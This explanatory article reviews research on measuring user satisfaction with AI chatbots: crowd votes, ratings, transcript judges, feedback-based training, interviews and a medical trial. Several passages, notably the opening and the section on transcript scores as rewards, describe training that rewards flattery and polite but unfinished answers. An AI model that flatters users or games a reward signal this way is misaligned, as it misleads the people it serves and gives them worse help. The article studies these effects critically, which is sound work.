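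Flattery helped models win even against opponents of equal strength. The pooled figure is higher, which implies that the more sycophantic models also tended to win for other reasons. Prolific attributes the higher figure to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that can't be right, because such models would lose often and pull the figure down.

Reinforcement learning can amplify even a 12 per cent advantage, as in the example of the weak business plan. A reward model that learned this advantage exactly would score the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers higher by ln 1.12, or 0.113 points. With β again at 0.05 and the two answers equally likely at first, training would raise the share of flattering answers to 91 per cent, even though people would pick the more flattering answer only 53 per cent of the time.

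If every company trained on crowd votes, all the models would become more flattering together. This might not show up in a ranking at all, because their relative positions could stay the same. So far, newer models in Prolific's data are no more sycophantic than older ones.

Crowd comparisons also miss whatever the raters don't ask about. In the HUMAINE paper, 71.5 per cent of conversations were requests for information and 2.4 per cent were for technical help. Participants were paid to hold a short conversation on a topic of their choice, and few people would use it to work on a codebase they maintain or a contract they are about to sign. Some Arena visitors do bring such work, but the site's overall score combines their votes with everyone else's.

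Users also vote within minutes of seeing the answers, usually before they have acted on them. Prolific asks participants how likely they would be to use the winner again, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.52 when participants favoured the winner on nearly everything and 4.27 when they preferred the loser on at least one question. A simple count of wins does not capture that difference. But the rating is still a prediction made in the same sitting, and a person who later discovers that the winning answer was wrong cannot change the vote. Prolific plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice, which would measure how consistent they are but not whether the advice they preferred turned out to be good.

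## Ratings, transcripts and the users who never rate

People visit Arena or join HUMAINE to compare models. Most users of a working product never rate it, but they do leave a transcript. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-service conversations that a consumer-goods company held by chatbot and phone over 30 days. Customers rated only 537 of them (6 per cent). GPT-4.1 read every transcript and estimated the customer's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for the unrated ones.

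If those estimates are right, the company's ratings greatly overstate how satisfied its users are. Hong and Potteiger wrote the paper for Dimension Labs, which has an interest in showing that the estimates are accurate because its software produced them.

### How well the estimates match customers' ratings

GPT-4.1 scored each conversation separately for overall satisfaction, the agent's handling, the outcome, the product and the effort the customer had to make. In the 385 rated chats with a usable overall score, that score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the customer's own rating, where 1 would mean that both put the chats in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for both outcome and handling, 0.56 for product and −0.54 for effort, which is negative because customers who had to make more effort tended to be less satisfied.

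Adding the component scores to the overall satisfaction score barely improves predictions of the rating. Overall satisfaction and outcome had a correlation of 0.94, and an average of all five scores predicted ratings slightly less well than overall satisfaction alone. This may be partly because one model assigned all the scores at once and kept them consistent.

The component scores are more useful when they differ. One customer of 20 years reported that the latest purchase had made a pet very sick. GPT-4.1 gave the agent a 5, the product a 1 and the overall conversation a 4, so a manager who saw only the overall score would have missed a possible safety problem.

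The correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.91 without the conversations where model and customer differed by two points or more. Hong and Potteiger argue that 0.65 therefore understates the agreement, but removing the largest disagreements makes any two sets of scores agree better. It is more informative to read those conversations, as the researchers did for 83 chats.

GPT-4.1 scored 39 of these chats too high. In 23 of them, the chatbot was fluent and polite but hadn't finished the task. For example, a customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack and the chatbot kept offering general guidance. GPT-4.1 predicted a 4, but the customer gave a 1. In 29 of the 44 chats it scored too low, the problem was still unsolved at the end but the customer was content with how the company had dealt with it. One customer who asked to speak to a human gave a 5 where GPT-4.1 had predicted a 2.

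The ratings also contain errors. A customer who had called the assistant very helpful gave it a 1 and explained that they just "wanted to press something".

### How much of the gap is self-selection

The paper describes 3.62 as the survey's result, but it is GPT-4.1's average estimate for the customers who gave ratings. The comparison with unrated conversations therefore correctly uses GPT-4.1's estimates for both groups. The paper also sometimes gives 2.91 as the average for all conversations, but that is the average for the unrated ones only. Combining the two groups gives about 2.95.

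Using one instrument doesn't guarantee that it makes the same errors in both groups. Let e be the model's average error, meaning its estimate minus the rating the customer gave or would have given. The real difference in satisfaction is then

$$\text{real gap}=0.71+e_{\text{unrated}}-e_{\text{rated}}$$

In the rated chats, the average error was within a hundredth of a point of zero, because the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Nobody knows the error for unrated conversations. The table shows what different values would imply, with no error for the rated ones:

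| Average error on unrated conversations | Rating those customers would have given | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 2.61 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 2.91 | 0.71 |
| −0.3 | 3.21 | 0.41 |
| −0.71 | 3.62 | 0 |

The model underestimated the user's rating by two points or more in 11 per cent of the rated chats. If such underestimates were twice as common in unrated conversations and nothing else changed, the model's estimates there would be at least 0.23 points too low on average, and the real gap would be less than half a point. If the large overestimates doubled instead, the real gap would be more than 0.9 points. An error big enough to remove the gap seems unlikely, but the paper can't establish how large the gap is.

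Self-selection could easily produce a gap of 0.71. If every customer would give either a 4 or a 2, satisfied customers would have to leave a rating about 10 per cent of the time, and dissatisfied ones about 2 per cent, to produce the two averages. Weighting the raters by age or region can't correct this if satisfaction affects who responds.

Part of the gap may instead come from the kind of conversation. Most of the ratings came from a form in the chat window, which phone callers never saw. Conversations linked to a record in the company's case system averaged 3.69, excluding nine that staff had flagged as risky. This is slightly above the average for rated conversations, although at least 437 of these 974 had no rating. Comparing rated and unrated conversations of the same type would show how much of the gap remains.

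### Complaints, corrections and repeated requests

A chatbot user who is unhappy with an answer may show it in the next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses four categories of such negative feedback, which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend devised in 2024: the user rephrases the request, points out that the answer is wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing. A request to label the axis of a chart, for instance, implies that the first chart wasn't good enough.

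People can apply these categories fairly consistently. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, and their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini did much worse when it had to label every message in a conversation. It found 36 per cent of the real feedback (its recall), and 61 per cent of its detections were correct (its precision). Most messages in this set contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have been right at least as often.

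The amount of feedback researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. Liu and colleagues examined 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. For *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 WildChat conversations for more explicit feedback. It found dissatisfaction in 9 per cent and satisfaction in 4 per cent.

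Written feedback came mostly from dissatisfied users, whereas the ratings in Hong and Potteiger's data seem to have come mostly from satisfied ones. A company that counted complaints would therefore estimate lower satisfaction than one that averaged ratings, even if both had the same customers.

### Turning complaints into training pairs

Shi and colleagues turned this feedback into training data. They gave GPT-4 nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about missing detail. GPT-4's agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. An earlier project had derived most of these signs from conversations in which users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so people who never rate had little influence on which signs were included.

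When a user complained about an answer, that answer became the rejected half of a preference pair. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, then wrote the preferred answer using that summary and an instruction to be safe. Shi and colleagues used the resulting 20,281 pairs first for imitation and then for direct preference optimisation.

The user had rejected one answer but never saw the other, so GPT-4's guess about what would have pleased them is only as good as its summary. Training on the pairs helped, but much of the benefit came from GPT-4's writing. Training Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, on these pairs raised its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 15.4 to 32.4 per cent. Training it on a similar number of pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback raised the rate to 30.5 per cent. The feedback therefore accounts for at most 2 of the 17 points, and some of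 that difference may come from the prompts, which also differed between the two sets.

The feedback looked more valuable when the model in training wrote both answers itself. In that setup, Alibaba's Qwen 2 scored 36.1 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent for the version without user feedback. However, GPT-4 judged these tests, rather than the users whose complaints had supplied the data.

### Where the feedback helped and where it hurt

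Liu and colleagues tested the value of the feedback's content more directly. They took requests whose first answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or with the complaint as well. They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on each set. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that researchers wrote. WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users. GPT-4 graded both, and higher scores are better:

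| Source of conversations and model trained | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised three of the four MT-Bench scores and lowered all four WildBench scores. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any of this training.

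Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, and that the training taught models to guess what users want beyond what they ask for instead of following instructions. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Training a model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe teaches it to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta, even though the feedback, while accurate, reflected only one user's preference.

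Praise was no safer as a signal, because messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. The researchers also tried a method that simply encourages praised answers and discourages criticised ones. It improved Mistral, which had started from a very low level, but made Vicuna worse on WildBench.

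In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied that the evaluation may be at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers with or without feedback explaining the fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96 per cent of the errors with feedback and 86 per cent without. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 78 per cent with feedback and 43 per cent without.

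They then took the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with feedback, and used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which revision was better. It chose the corrected one just 55 per cent of the time. But when it compared the original answers with the damaged ones, which were otherwise nearly identical, it chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. So the judge could detect the error, but often missed it when the two answers also differed in other ways.

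This is a good reason to doubt an LLM judge that finds no benefit from feedback. It doesn't overturn the WildBench result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and trained no models. Their results on real conversations are also less reliable, since the judge that assessed whether a revision solved the user's problem agreed with a human check at 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback.

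As in the vegan example, some of the feedback in their data applied only to particular users. A model that sorted the real feedback classified only 48 per cent of it as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

### Dissatisfaction that users reported themselves

Agreement between GPT-4 and outside readers shows only that they interpret a message the same way. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. In the English data, 17.8 per cent of the 824 user messages followed such an answer.

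The researchers scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as it goes from flagging only the likeliest cases to catching every real case. Random guessing scores 17.8 per cent, the prevalence of the cases being detected. The best detector scored 33.2 per cent, and GPT-5.1, given only the user's message, scored about 26 per cent.

Even this modest result may overstate how much the detectors learned from users' reactions. Messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, so a detector might have recognised the conversation. BERT-small, one of the small models that Saito and colleagues trained, also scored almost as well from ChatGPT's answer alone (32.0 per cent) as from the user's reaction to it (33.1 per cent).

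The examples show why the task is hard. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, marked the answer as dissatisfying, and then asked for "5 more", which looks like a request from a satisfied user. A Japanese user clearly corrected ChatGPT, telling it that it had the wrong television programme, but had not marked the answer.

Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some detectors in English, because a sudden change of style can signal annoyance. The comparison helped the same type of detector little or not at all in Polish and Japanese. Those samples had only 20 and 26 conversations, so the difference may not be real.

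Saito and colleagues had to discard 50 of the 157 English conversations because the user left after a dissatisfying answer without replying. Nearly a third of the conversations therefore contained no reaction to analyse. This is the most important limitation, because a detector that relies on complaints will miss these users however good it becomes.

### What a user's history adds

Two people can also give the same answer different ratings because one wanted more detail or is generally harder to please. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested whether knowing someone's earlier ratings helps. Ninety people, many of them students, held conversations in Chinese about learning a skill or planning recipes, gifts or travel, and rated 6,474 answers from 1 to 5.

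A language model predicted a person's ratings in one type of task from their ratings in the others. It summarised what separated that person's 3s from their 4s and their 4s from their 5s, then used the summary to score new answers. A final step adjusted the scores to match the person's usual range.

The table compares this evaluator with simpler ones. An answer counts as dissatisfying if the user rated it 3 or lower. F1 combines precision and recall, so a detector that finds 37 per cent of the dissatisfying answers, and is right 37 per cent of the time when it flags one, has an F1 of 0.37.

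| Evaluator | Rank correlation with users | F1 for dissatisfying answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from any judge without the user's history | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| User's scores for similar earlier answers | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Summary of the user's history, with adjustment | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Reusing a person's old scores, without judging the new answer, achieved nearly the same correlation as the full method. Much of the benefit of using a person's history therefore comes from knowing how generously they rate. The full method was clearly better at finding answers that dissatisfied someone, a task where it helps to know what that person expects.

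Wang and colleagues then used their evaluator to compare newer models on 300 of the recorded situations. They present the resulting benchmark, PersTurnBench, as a way to screen models before a study with people. With a correlation of 0.37, it can't replace such a study. No participant rated the new answers, and the test stops after one reply, so it doesn't show whether the user would have continued happily.

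### Choosing a use that fits the evidence

These methods are accurate enough to help a company decide which conversations its staff should read. If a team reads 100 random messages from data like Saito's, about 18 will follow an answer that dissatisfied the user. If a detector with a precision of 33 per cent chooses the messages, the number rises to 33. The other 67 take some time to read but do no harm. The team should also read conversations that stop suddenly and a random sample of those the detector did not flag, since these will contain the failures it can't recognise. A complaint that explains what went wrong can become a test for the next version, with the user's correction as part of the expected answer.

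A model that scores satisfaction too high or too low can still track a trend, but only if its errors stay the same over time. A change to the product can alter those errors. In Hong and Potteiger's rated chats, GPT-4.1 scored 6 per cent of conversations at least two points too high because the chatbot was polite. If an update doubled the share of such conversations, and they replaced ones the model scored correctly, the average error would rise by at least 0.12 points, which could hide a fall in satisfaction. Hong and Potteiger didn't repeat the scoring to see how much it varies between runs.

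Adjusting scores to a user's history can hide a trend completely. One version that Wang and colleagues tested shifts a set of scores so that its average equals the user's past average:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}+\text{past average}-\text{average raw score in this set}$$

Suppose a user's past average is 4.2. If this month's raw scores average 3.5, the formula adds 0.7 to each. If the product gets worse and next month's scores average 3.0, the formula adds 1.2, so the adjusted average is 4.2 in both months, apart from rounding. The adjustment can help identify a user's worst conversations within a month, but to compare months, a company needs the raw scores, produced with the same model and instructions each time. It also needs a similar mix of conversations each month and regular checks against ratings from a random sample of customers, with active follow-up to get their answers.

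The evidence for using transcript scores as a reward is much weaker. Training would favour whatever the scorer overrates, such as polite replies that don't finish the task, much as Meta's thumbs-up predictors favoured farewells. WildFeedback shows that complaints can contribute to useful training data, but Liu and colleagues found that the same kind of data can make a model worse at following detailed requests. A reward that penalised only complaints would also be no lower for a user who gave up and left without complaining than for a satisfied one.

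## Interviews and trials with real users

A transcript contains only what the user chose to type, so researchers can learn more by asking people to explain their reactions, or by giving them a task and checking whether they complete it. Both methods are slow and expensive, so many researchers use substitutes. A *simulated user* is a language model or set of records that stands in for a person, and an LLM judge stands in for that person's opinion.

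Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, reviewed 31 papers on personalising language models, all from a leading 2025 conference. Only two included tests with the people the methods were meant to help. Balepur and colleagues then built their own personalised product and evaluated it both with and without real users.

### A research assistant that profiles its user

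MyScholarQA is a *deep-research* tool, which searches for scientific papers and combines them into a long report with citations. Most such tools give the same report to a beginner and an expert. With MyScholarQA, the user first provides some papers that reflect their interests. A language model uses these to write a profile of 25 statements about what the user knows, how they do research, how they write, whom they write for and what they believe. Each statement cites the papers it is based on, and the user can edit any statement or switch it off.

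When the user asks a question, MyScholarQA proposes "actions", which are changes it could make to the report. An action might add a section on metrics or restrict the search to one kind of paper. Some actions are based on the profile and others only on the question. The user picks the ones they want, and the finished report highlights the passages that carry them out.

For the offline evaluation, Balepur and colleagues paired questions from an existing benchmark with simulated users. Each simulated user was a set of computer science papers with the same first author, and that author had never asked the question. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied most of the 16 measures. The researchers had revised the judge's instructions until it agreed well with a human check. Agreement was 82 to 97 per cent for nearly all the measures they tested.

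The judge found that 97 per cent of MyScholarQA's profile statements were consistent with the papers they cited. Given a profile, it preferred the personalised actions to the generic ones 91 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on which model wrote them. MyScholarQA's reports beat those of every competing tool on at least three of five measures.

The preference for personalised actions is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge that has just read a profile can identify the actions that match it, but a match doesn't mean that the person wants the action. In an earlier trial, five students liked personalised and generic actions about equally often, roughly 60 per cent of the time, although all five preferred personalised reports to generic ones.

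### What 21 researchers objected to

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers who already used deep-research tools. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own. For 90 minutes they thought aloud as they worked through their profiles, chose actions and rated the reports.

The participants were satisfied with 73 per cent of the 1,044 items they judged. One researcher read all the judgements and grouped the reasons for dissatisfaction into 20 kinds of complaint. The table gives the nine most common, each as a share of the complaints about that part of the product.

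| Part | Complaint | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 28% |
| Profile | Applies something to all the user's work that is true of only some | 18% |
| Profile | States a convention that everyone in the field follows | 13% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12% |
| Action | Would narrow the report too much | 44% |
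| Action | Strays from the purpose of the question | 24% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format | 25% |
| Report | Ignores part of what an action asked for | 23% |

A profile statement can agree with every paper it cites and still be wrong about the person. For example, someone may have used a method in two papers because a co-author liked it. The judge could check the statement only against the papers, while the participant knew the history behind them.

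Some of the rarer complaints depend even more on the individual. Participants rejected some profile statements that were true but concerned work they didn't care about. They also rejected some actions because they doubted that MyScholarQA could carry them out, and one avoided complex actions until the tool had shown that it "understood the basics". In interviews, some participants instead trusted the tool too much. When a report had no highlighted text for an action, they concluded that no relevant research existed, although the tool had failed to find or mark it.

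Balepur and colleagues' offline measures gave some warning of two of the nine errors, so their claim that all nine were invisible to those measures is too strong. On one measure, personalised actions conflicted with the question more often than generic ones for all four models tested. The researchers noticed this and went ahead partly to find out whether users would mind. Another measure tested whether reports carried out the actions, and MyScholarQA succeeded 83 per cent of the time. The offline measures did not show how much these two problems would bother users, and they largely missed the other seven.

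### Could a better prompt have found them?

The researchers next tested whether LLM judges could have predicted the complaints. For each output that a participant disliked, they added two that the same participant liked, one chosen at random and one for its similar style. Four models then predicted whether the participant had been satisfied with each output. The models received the same material as the participant, along with a definition of the possible fault and six worked examples.

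Participants liked two-thirds of the outputs, so a judge that always predicts satisfaction is right 67 per cent of the time. None of the four models did significantly better than that on any of the nine faults. Giving them fewer examples, or none, didn't help, and neither did a simpler prompt that left out the definition and asked only whether the user would be satisfied. The judges had agreed well with people about whether a statement contradicted a paper, but they were not as good at predicting whether a particular reader would like an output.

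However, the test was small. The published percentages are consistent with about 18 complaints for the rarest of the nine faults, which would give 54 outputs to classify. With so few outputs, a judge would have to be right about 80 per cent of the time to beat the baseline convincingly, and the researchers' correction for running many tests raised the required accuracy further. A judge with a modest ability to predict complaints could therefore have failed the test.

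Accuracy can also understate how useful a judge is. Suppose people dislike 30 of 90 outputs, and a judge flags 15 of those along with 15 of the 60 that people liked. It is right about 60 outputs, as is a judge that never flags anything. But people disliked half of the outputs it flagged, compared with a third of the whole set, so it could still help staff choose what to read, like the detectors of dissatisfaction in transcripts. The experiment is good evidence against replacing users' ratings with an off-the-shelf judge, but weaker evidence that such a judge provides no useful information. Balepur and colleagues suggest training a model on real users' satisfaction instead, which would require collecting the ratings that simulation was meant to avoid.

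The interviews have limits too. All the participants were computer scientists who used one product for an hour and a half and had to guess whether its reports would save them time later. One participant thought it could save days, but nobody measured whether it did.

### Reactions that users keep to themselves

An interview takes people away from their normal use of a chatbot. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to collect explanations during the conversation itself. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific and asked each to do two everyday tasks of their choice with a chatbot, with ten minutes for each task. Participants could write their reason for sending each message and their reaction to each reply, including where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The chatbot did not receive these notes.

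Participants wrote 10,174 notes about 20 models, without knowing which model they were using. One beginner who wanted to learn the piano complained in private notes that the first reply gave too much information at once and that the third had too many bullet points. The next message to the chatbot mentioned neither complaint and only asked it to concentrate on jazz and classical music. Someone reading only the transcript would have thought the learner was satisfied and asking a follow-up question.

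Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations. People usually went on to extend the task, whatever their reaction to a reply. The researchers also had three leading models infer users' reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message if there was one. The models' guesses averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (no meaningful overlap with the real reaction) to 5 (a full match).

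GPT-5.4 sorted the reactions into five types. Of these reactions, 72 per cent were explicit approval, 12 per cent were complaints about missing or irrelevant content, 6 per cent were complaints about style, and 6 per cent were complaints about the reply's scope or level of detail, such as "Way too detailed." In the rest, the user was mostly happy but wanted a small change.

Approval ranged from 55 to 82 per cent across the 20 models. Gemma 4 26B, one of Google's smaller open models, was among those above 80 per cent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was near the bottom and had the largest share of complaints about scope. A benchmark that marks answers as right or wrong would not show this fault, because a correct answer gets full marks whatever its length.

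Only about 50 people used each model, and they chose their own tasks, so some of the difference between models is due to chance. The labels are also less detailed than the notes. The piano learner liked the third reply's realism and disliked its bullet points, but GPT-5.4 had to give each reaction a single label.

The largest uncertainty is how much asking for comments changes people's opinions. Jin and colleagues told participants that they would evaluate the quality of the notes, and a person who has to write something about every reply may notice faults they would otherwise have ignored. The researchers acknowledge that this can make opinions sharper or more extreme. Some of the 1,000 complaints may therefore be about faults that would never have affected how the person felt about the product.

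Jin and colleagues also used the notes for training. They had a model rewrite the replies that people disliked, then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to prefer the rewritten versions. Its style-corrected win rate on ArenaHard rose from 22.5 to 43.6 per cent when the rewrites used complaints in the messages, and to 48.1 per cent when they used the private notes. Most of the gain came without the notes, and the remaining 4.5 points may reflect the greater number of complaints in the notes as much as their content. An LLM judge again decided the result.

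### From comments to counts

A remark in an interview can show that one person had a problem. To turn many remarks into evidence, researchers use a *coding scheme*, a list of categories with a definition and examples for each. They usually read a sample of comments, draft the categories, and have two people label the same comments separately. Disagreements may mean the definitions are unclear, so the researchers revise them before labelling the rest.

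The percentage of labels on which two coders agree can be misleading when a category is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each coder had assigned the same number of each label at random. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 comments as "too long", and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82 per cent, by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, so the agreement is much weaker than 90 per cent suggests.

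In the deep-research study, a second researcher checked 60 of the first researcher's labels and agreed with 90 per cent. With so many categories, chance agreement would have been low. But checking someone else's label is easier than choosing one independently, so the figure probably overstates how often two separate coders would have agreed.

Good coding still doesn't show how many users have a problem. The percentages for MyScholarQA are shares of complaints, and 21 people made all 1,044 judgements, so a few demanding participants could have supplied many of the complaints. Interviews with 21 people are also more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. A fault that affects 10 per cent of users has an 89 per cent chance of affecting at least one of 21 randomly chosen people, while one that affects 1 per cent has a 19 per cent chance.

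When a fault comes up in interviews, the sample gives only a very rough idea of how common it is. If 3 of 21 people mention it, the true share could plausibly be from 3 to 36 per cent. The company therefore asks a random sample of users a plain question about each complaint, such as whether the last report was too vague to use. If 140 of 1,000 people say yes, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Asking everyone the same question also picks up people who had the problem but didn't think to mention it.

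### Complaints and ratings of voice assistants

A frequent complaint may not be an important one, and comparing users' comments with their ratings can help show whether it is. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had 776 Americans each talk to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes. Some chatted freely, some had a topic with suggested goals, and some had to complete a simulated task such as booking a flight. Afterwards they rated the assistant from 1 to 6 on five questions and explained their ratings.

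GPT-5.2 coded the explanations. It picked out the 621 that expressed dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement, drew up 25 categories from them, and assigned each comment to one or more categories. The most common complaint was a robotic or unnatural way of speaking, which appeared in 43 per cent of the 621. Failure to carry out a task was next at 24 per cent, followed by slow responses at 23 per cent. Poor speech recognition appeared in 9 per cent.

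People's overall ratings followed the assistant's usefulness more closely than its voice, although they often mentioned the voice. Across individual conversations, overall satisfaction correlated at 0.78 with how effectively the assistant had helped with the task, 0.77 with the quality of its responses and 0.63 with how natural it sounded. The best-liked assistant, GPT-4o audio, also drew the most complaints about delay.

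Five of the seven models produced only text, and Gan and colleagues gave all five the same speech synthesiser. Some of the complaints about robotic speech were about this synthesiser rather than the models, so a company using one of those models could fix the problem by changing the voice.

The table compares average satisfaction and task effectiveness with scores on a large collection of audio benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

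| Model | Satisfaction | Task effectiveness | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 4.98 | 4.95 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 4.67 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o mini, with separate speech tools | 4.51 | 4.75 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 4.39 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 4.04 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 3.69 | 4.18 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 3.55 | 0.384 |

Average satisfaction and average task effectiveness had a correlation of 0.96 across the seven models, but the two rankings differed slightly. GPT-4o mini with separate speech tools ranked second for effectiveness and third for satisfaction. GPT-4o mini audio scored higher than Voxtral Small on effectiveness but lower on satisfaction.

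Each of these gaps is small enough on its own to be chance. The difference between the two ratings is more informative because the same people gave both. Users of GPT-4o mini audio rated its effectiveness half a point above their overall satisfaction, while users of Voxtral Small rated the two almost equally. A rough calculation from the published errors suggests that chance would not easily produce this contrast. Something other than task progress made GPT-4o mini audio less pleasant to use.

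The benchmark missed larger differences. GPT-4o audio and Qwen3-Omni had the same benchmark score, but users rated them more than three-quarters of a point apart. Across the seven models, benchmark scores and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.85. With so few models, the uncertainty range is about 0.27 to 0.98, which is too wide to establish how well the benchmark would predict satisfaction with another model.

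Gan and colleagues also trained a formula to predict satisfaction from 100 selected benchmark items, and reported a correlation of 0.98. They point out that this is inflated, because each correlation covered seven models and the formula had been trained on the ratings of six of them. The formula may make it possible to compare similar voice models without new human ratings, but a new kind of model would need them.

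### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Until recently, a company had to choose between a few long interviews and many short survey answers. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude. In one week, it interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) describes the results.

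The interviewer asked everyone the same set of questions and improvised follow-ups based on their answers. The set questions included what AI would do for the person if they could "wave a magic wand", whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and how AI might develop in ways contrary to what they valued. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers are not a rating of Claude.

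Claude then classified the interviews, assigning each person one main wish but allowing several worries. The most common wish, at 19 per cent, was to do better work by handing over routine tasks. Personal growth or wellbeing was the main wish for 14 per cent, help with managing daily life for another 14 per cent, and more free time for 11 per cent.

When asked follow-up questions, many people who had begun by talking about productivity explained that they wanted to get home earlier or spend time with relatives. A log of their requests would have contained only emails and reports. Their purpose matters for evaluation because an assistant that drafts more emails in the same working day improves a productivity measure without giving them what they wanted.

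When asked, 81 per cent of respondents said AI had taken a step towards their vision. The largest group, 32 per cent of all respondents, said it had sped up their work. Another 17 per cent said it had helped them think something through, and 10 per cent said it had helped them learn. The 19 per cent for whom AI had not taken such a step included people who had received unreliable answers and people who wanted something it couldn't yet do. One German respondent wanted AI to empty the dishwasher and leave painting and poetry to people.

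The 81 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret, because a single useful experience is enough for someone to say that AI has "ever taken a step" towards a goal, even if it has failed them many times since. Unreliability was also the most common worry, at 27 per cent. Anthropic found that 37 per cent of people said anywhere in their interviews that AI's errors got in the way of good decisions, and 79 per cent of those people had experienced this themselves. The same interviews therefore gave different figures for similar problems, depending on the definition given to the classifier.

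As with Arena's votes, the large number of interviews doesn't make the volunteers representative. Anthropic notes that they had found enough value in Claude to keep using it. People who had tried it and left were mostly absent. If invited users for whom AI had delivered were twice as likely to accept as the others, a result of 81 per cent among volunteers would correspond to 68 per cent among everyone invited.

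The interview also asked about hopes before worries, which may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive. The company's own model, Claude, conducted the interviews and coded the replies. Some people may be more polite about AI when an AI interviews them, while others may be more open than with a stranger. If Claude misinterpreted a certain kind of criticism, it could make the same mistake when choosing a follow-up question and when classifying the answer, and the mistake would recur across thousands of interviews. Independent coders could test for this by labelling a random sample of replies in several languages without seeing Claude's labels.

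The interviews are most useful for learning what people are trying to achieve and which failures they remember. They can't establish what share of all users AI has helped.

### Good answers and poor decisions

Measuring an outcome requires a task whose result someone else can check. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, that used such a task. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use any other source.

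When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

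Much of the drop in performance happened in the conversation. Participants often left out details that a doctor would have asked about, and they didn't always recognise or act on a model's correct suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people gave a model similar descriptions of the symptoms of a bleed on the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

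Neither tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with a language model playing the patient predicted these failures. A simulated patient can presumably give a full, orderly account of its symptoms and pick out the important part of the reply more easily than a real person, who may not know which symptom matters. Balepur and colleagues found the same weakness with their simulated researchers, but here it affected whether people reached the right decision as well as whether they liked the answer.

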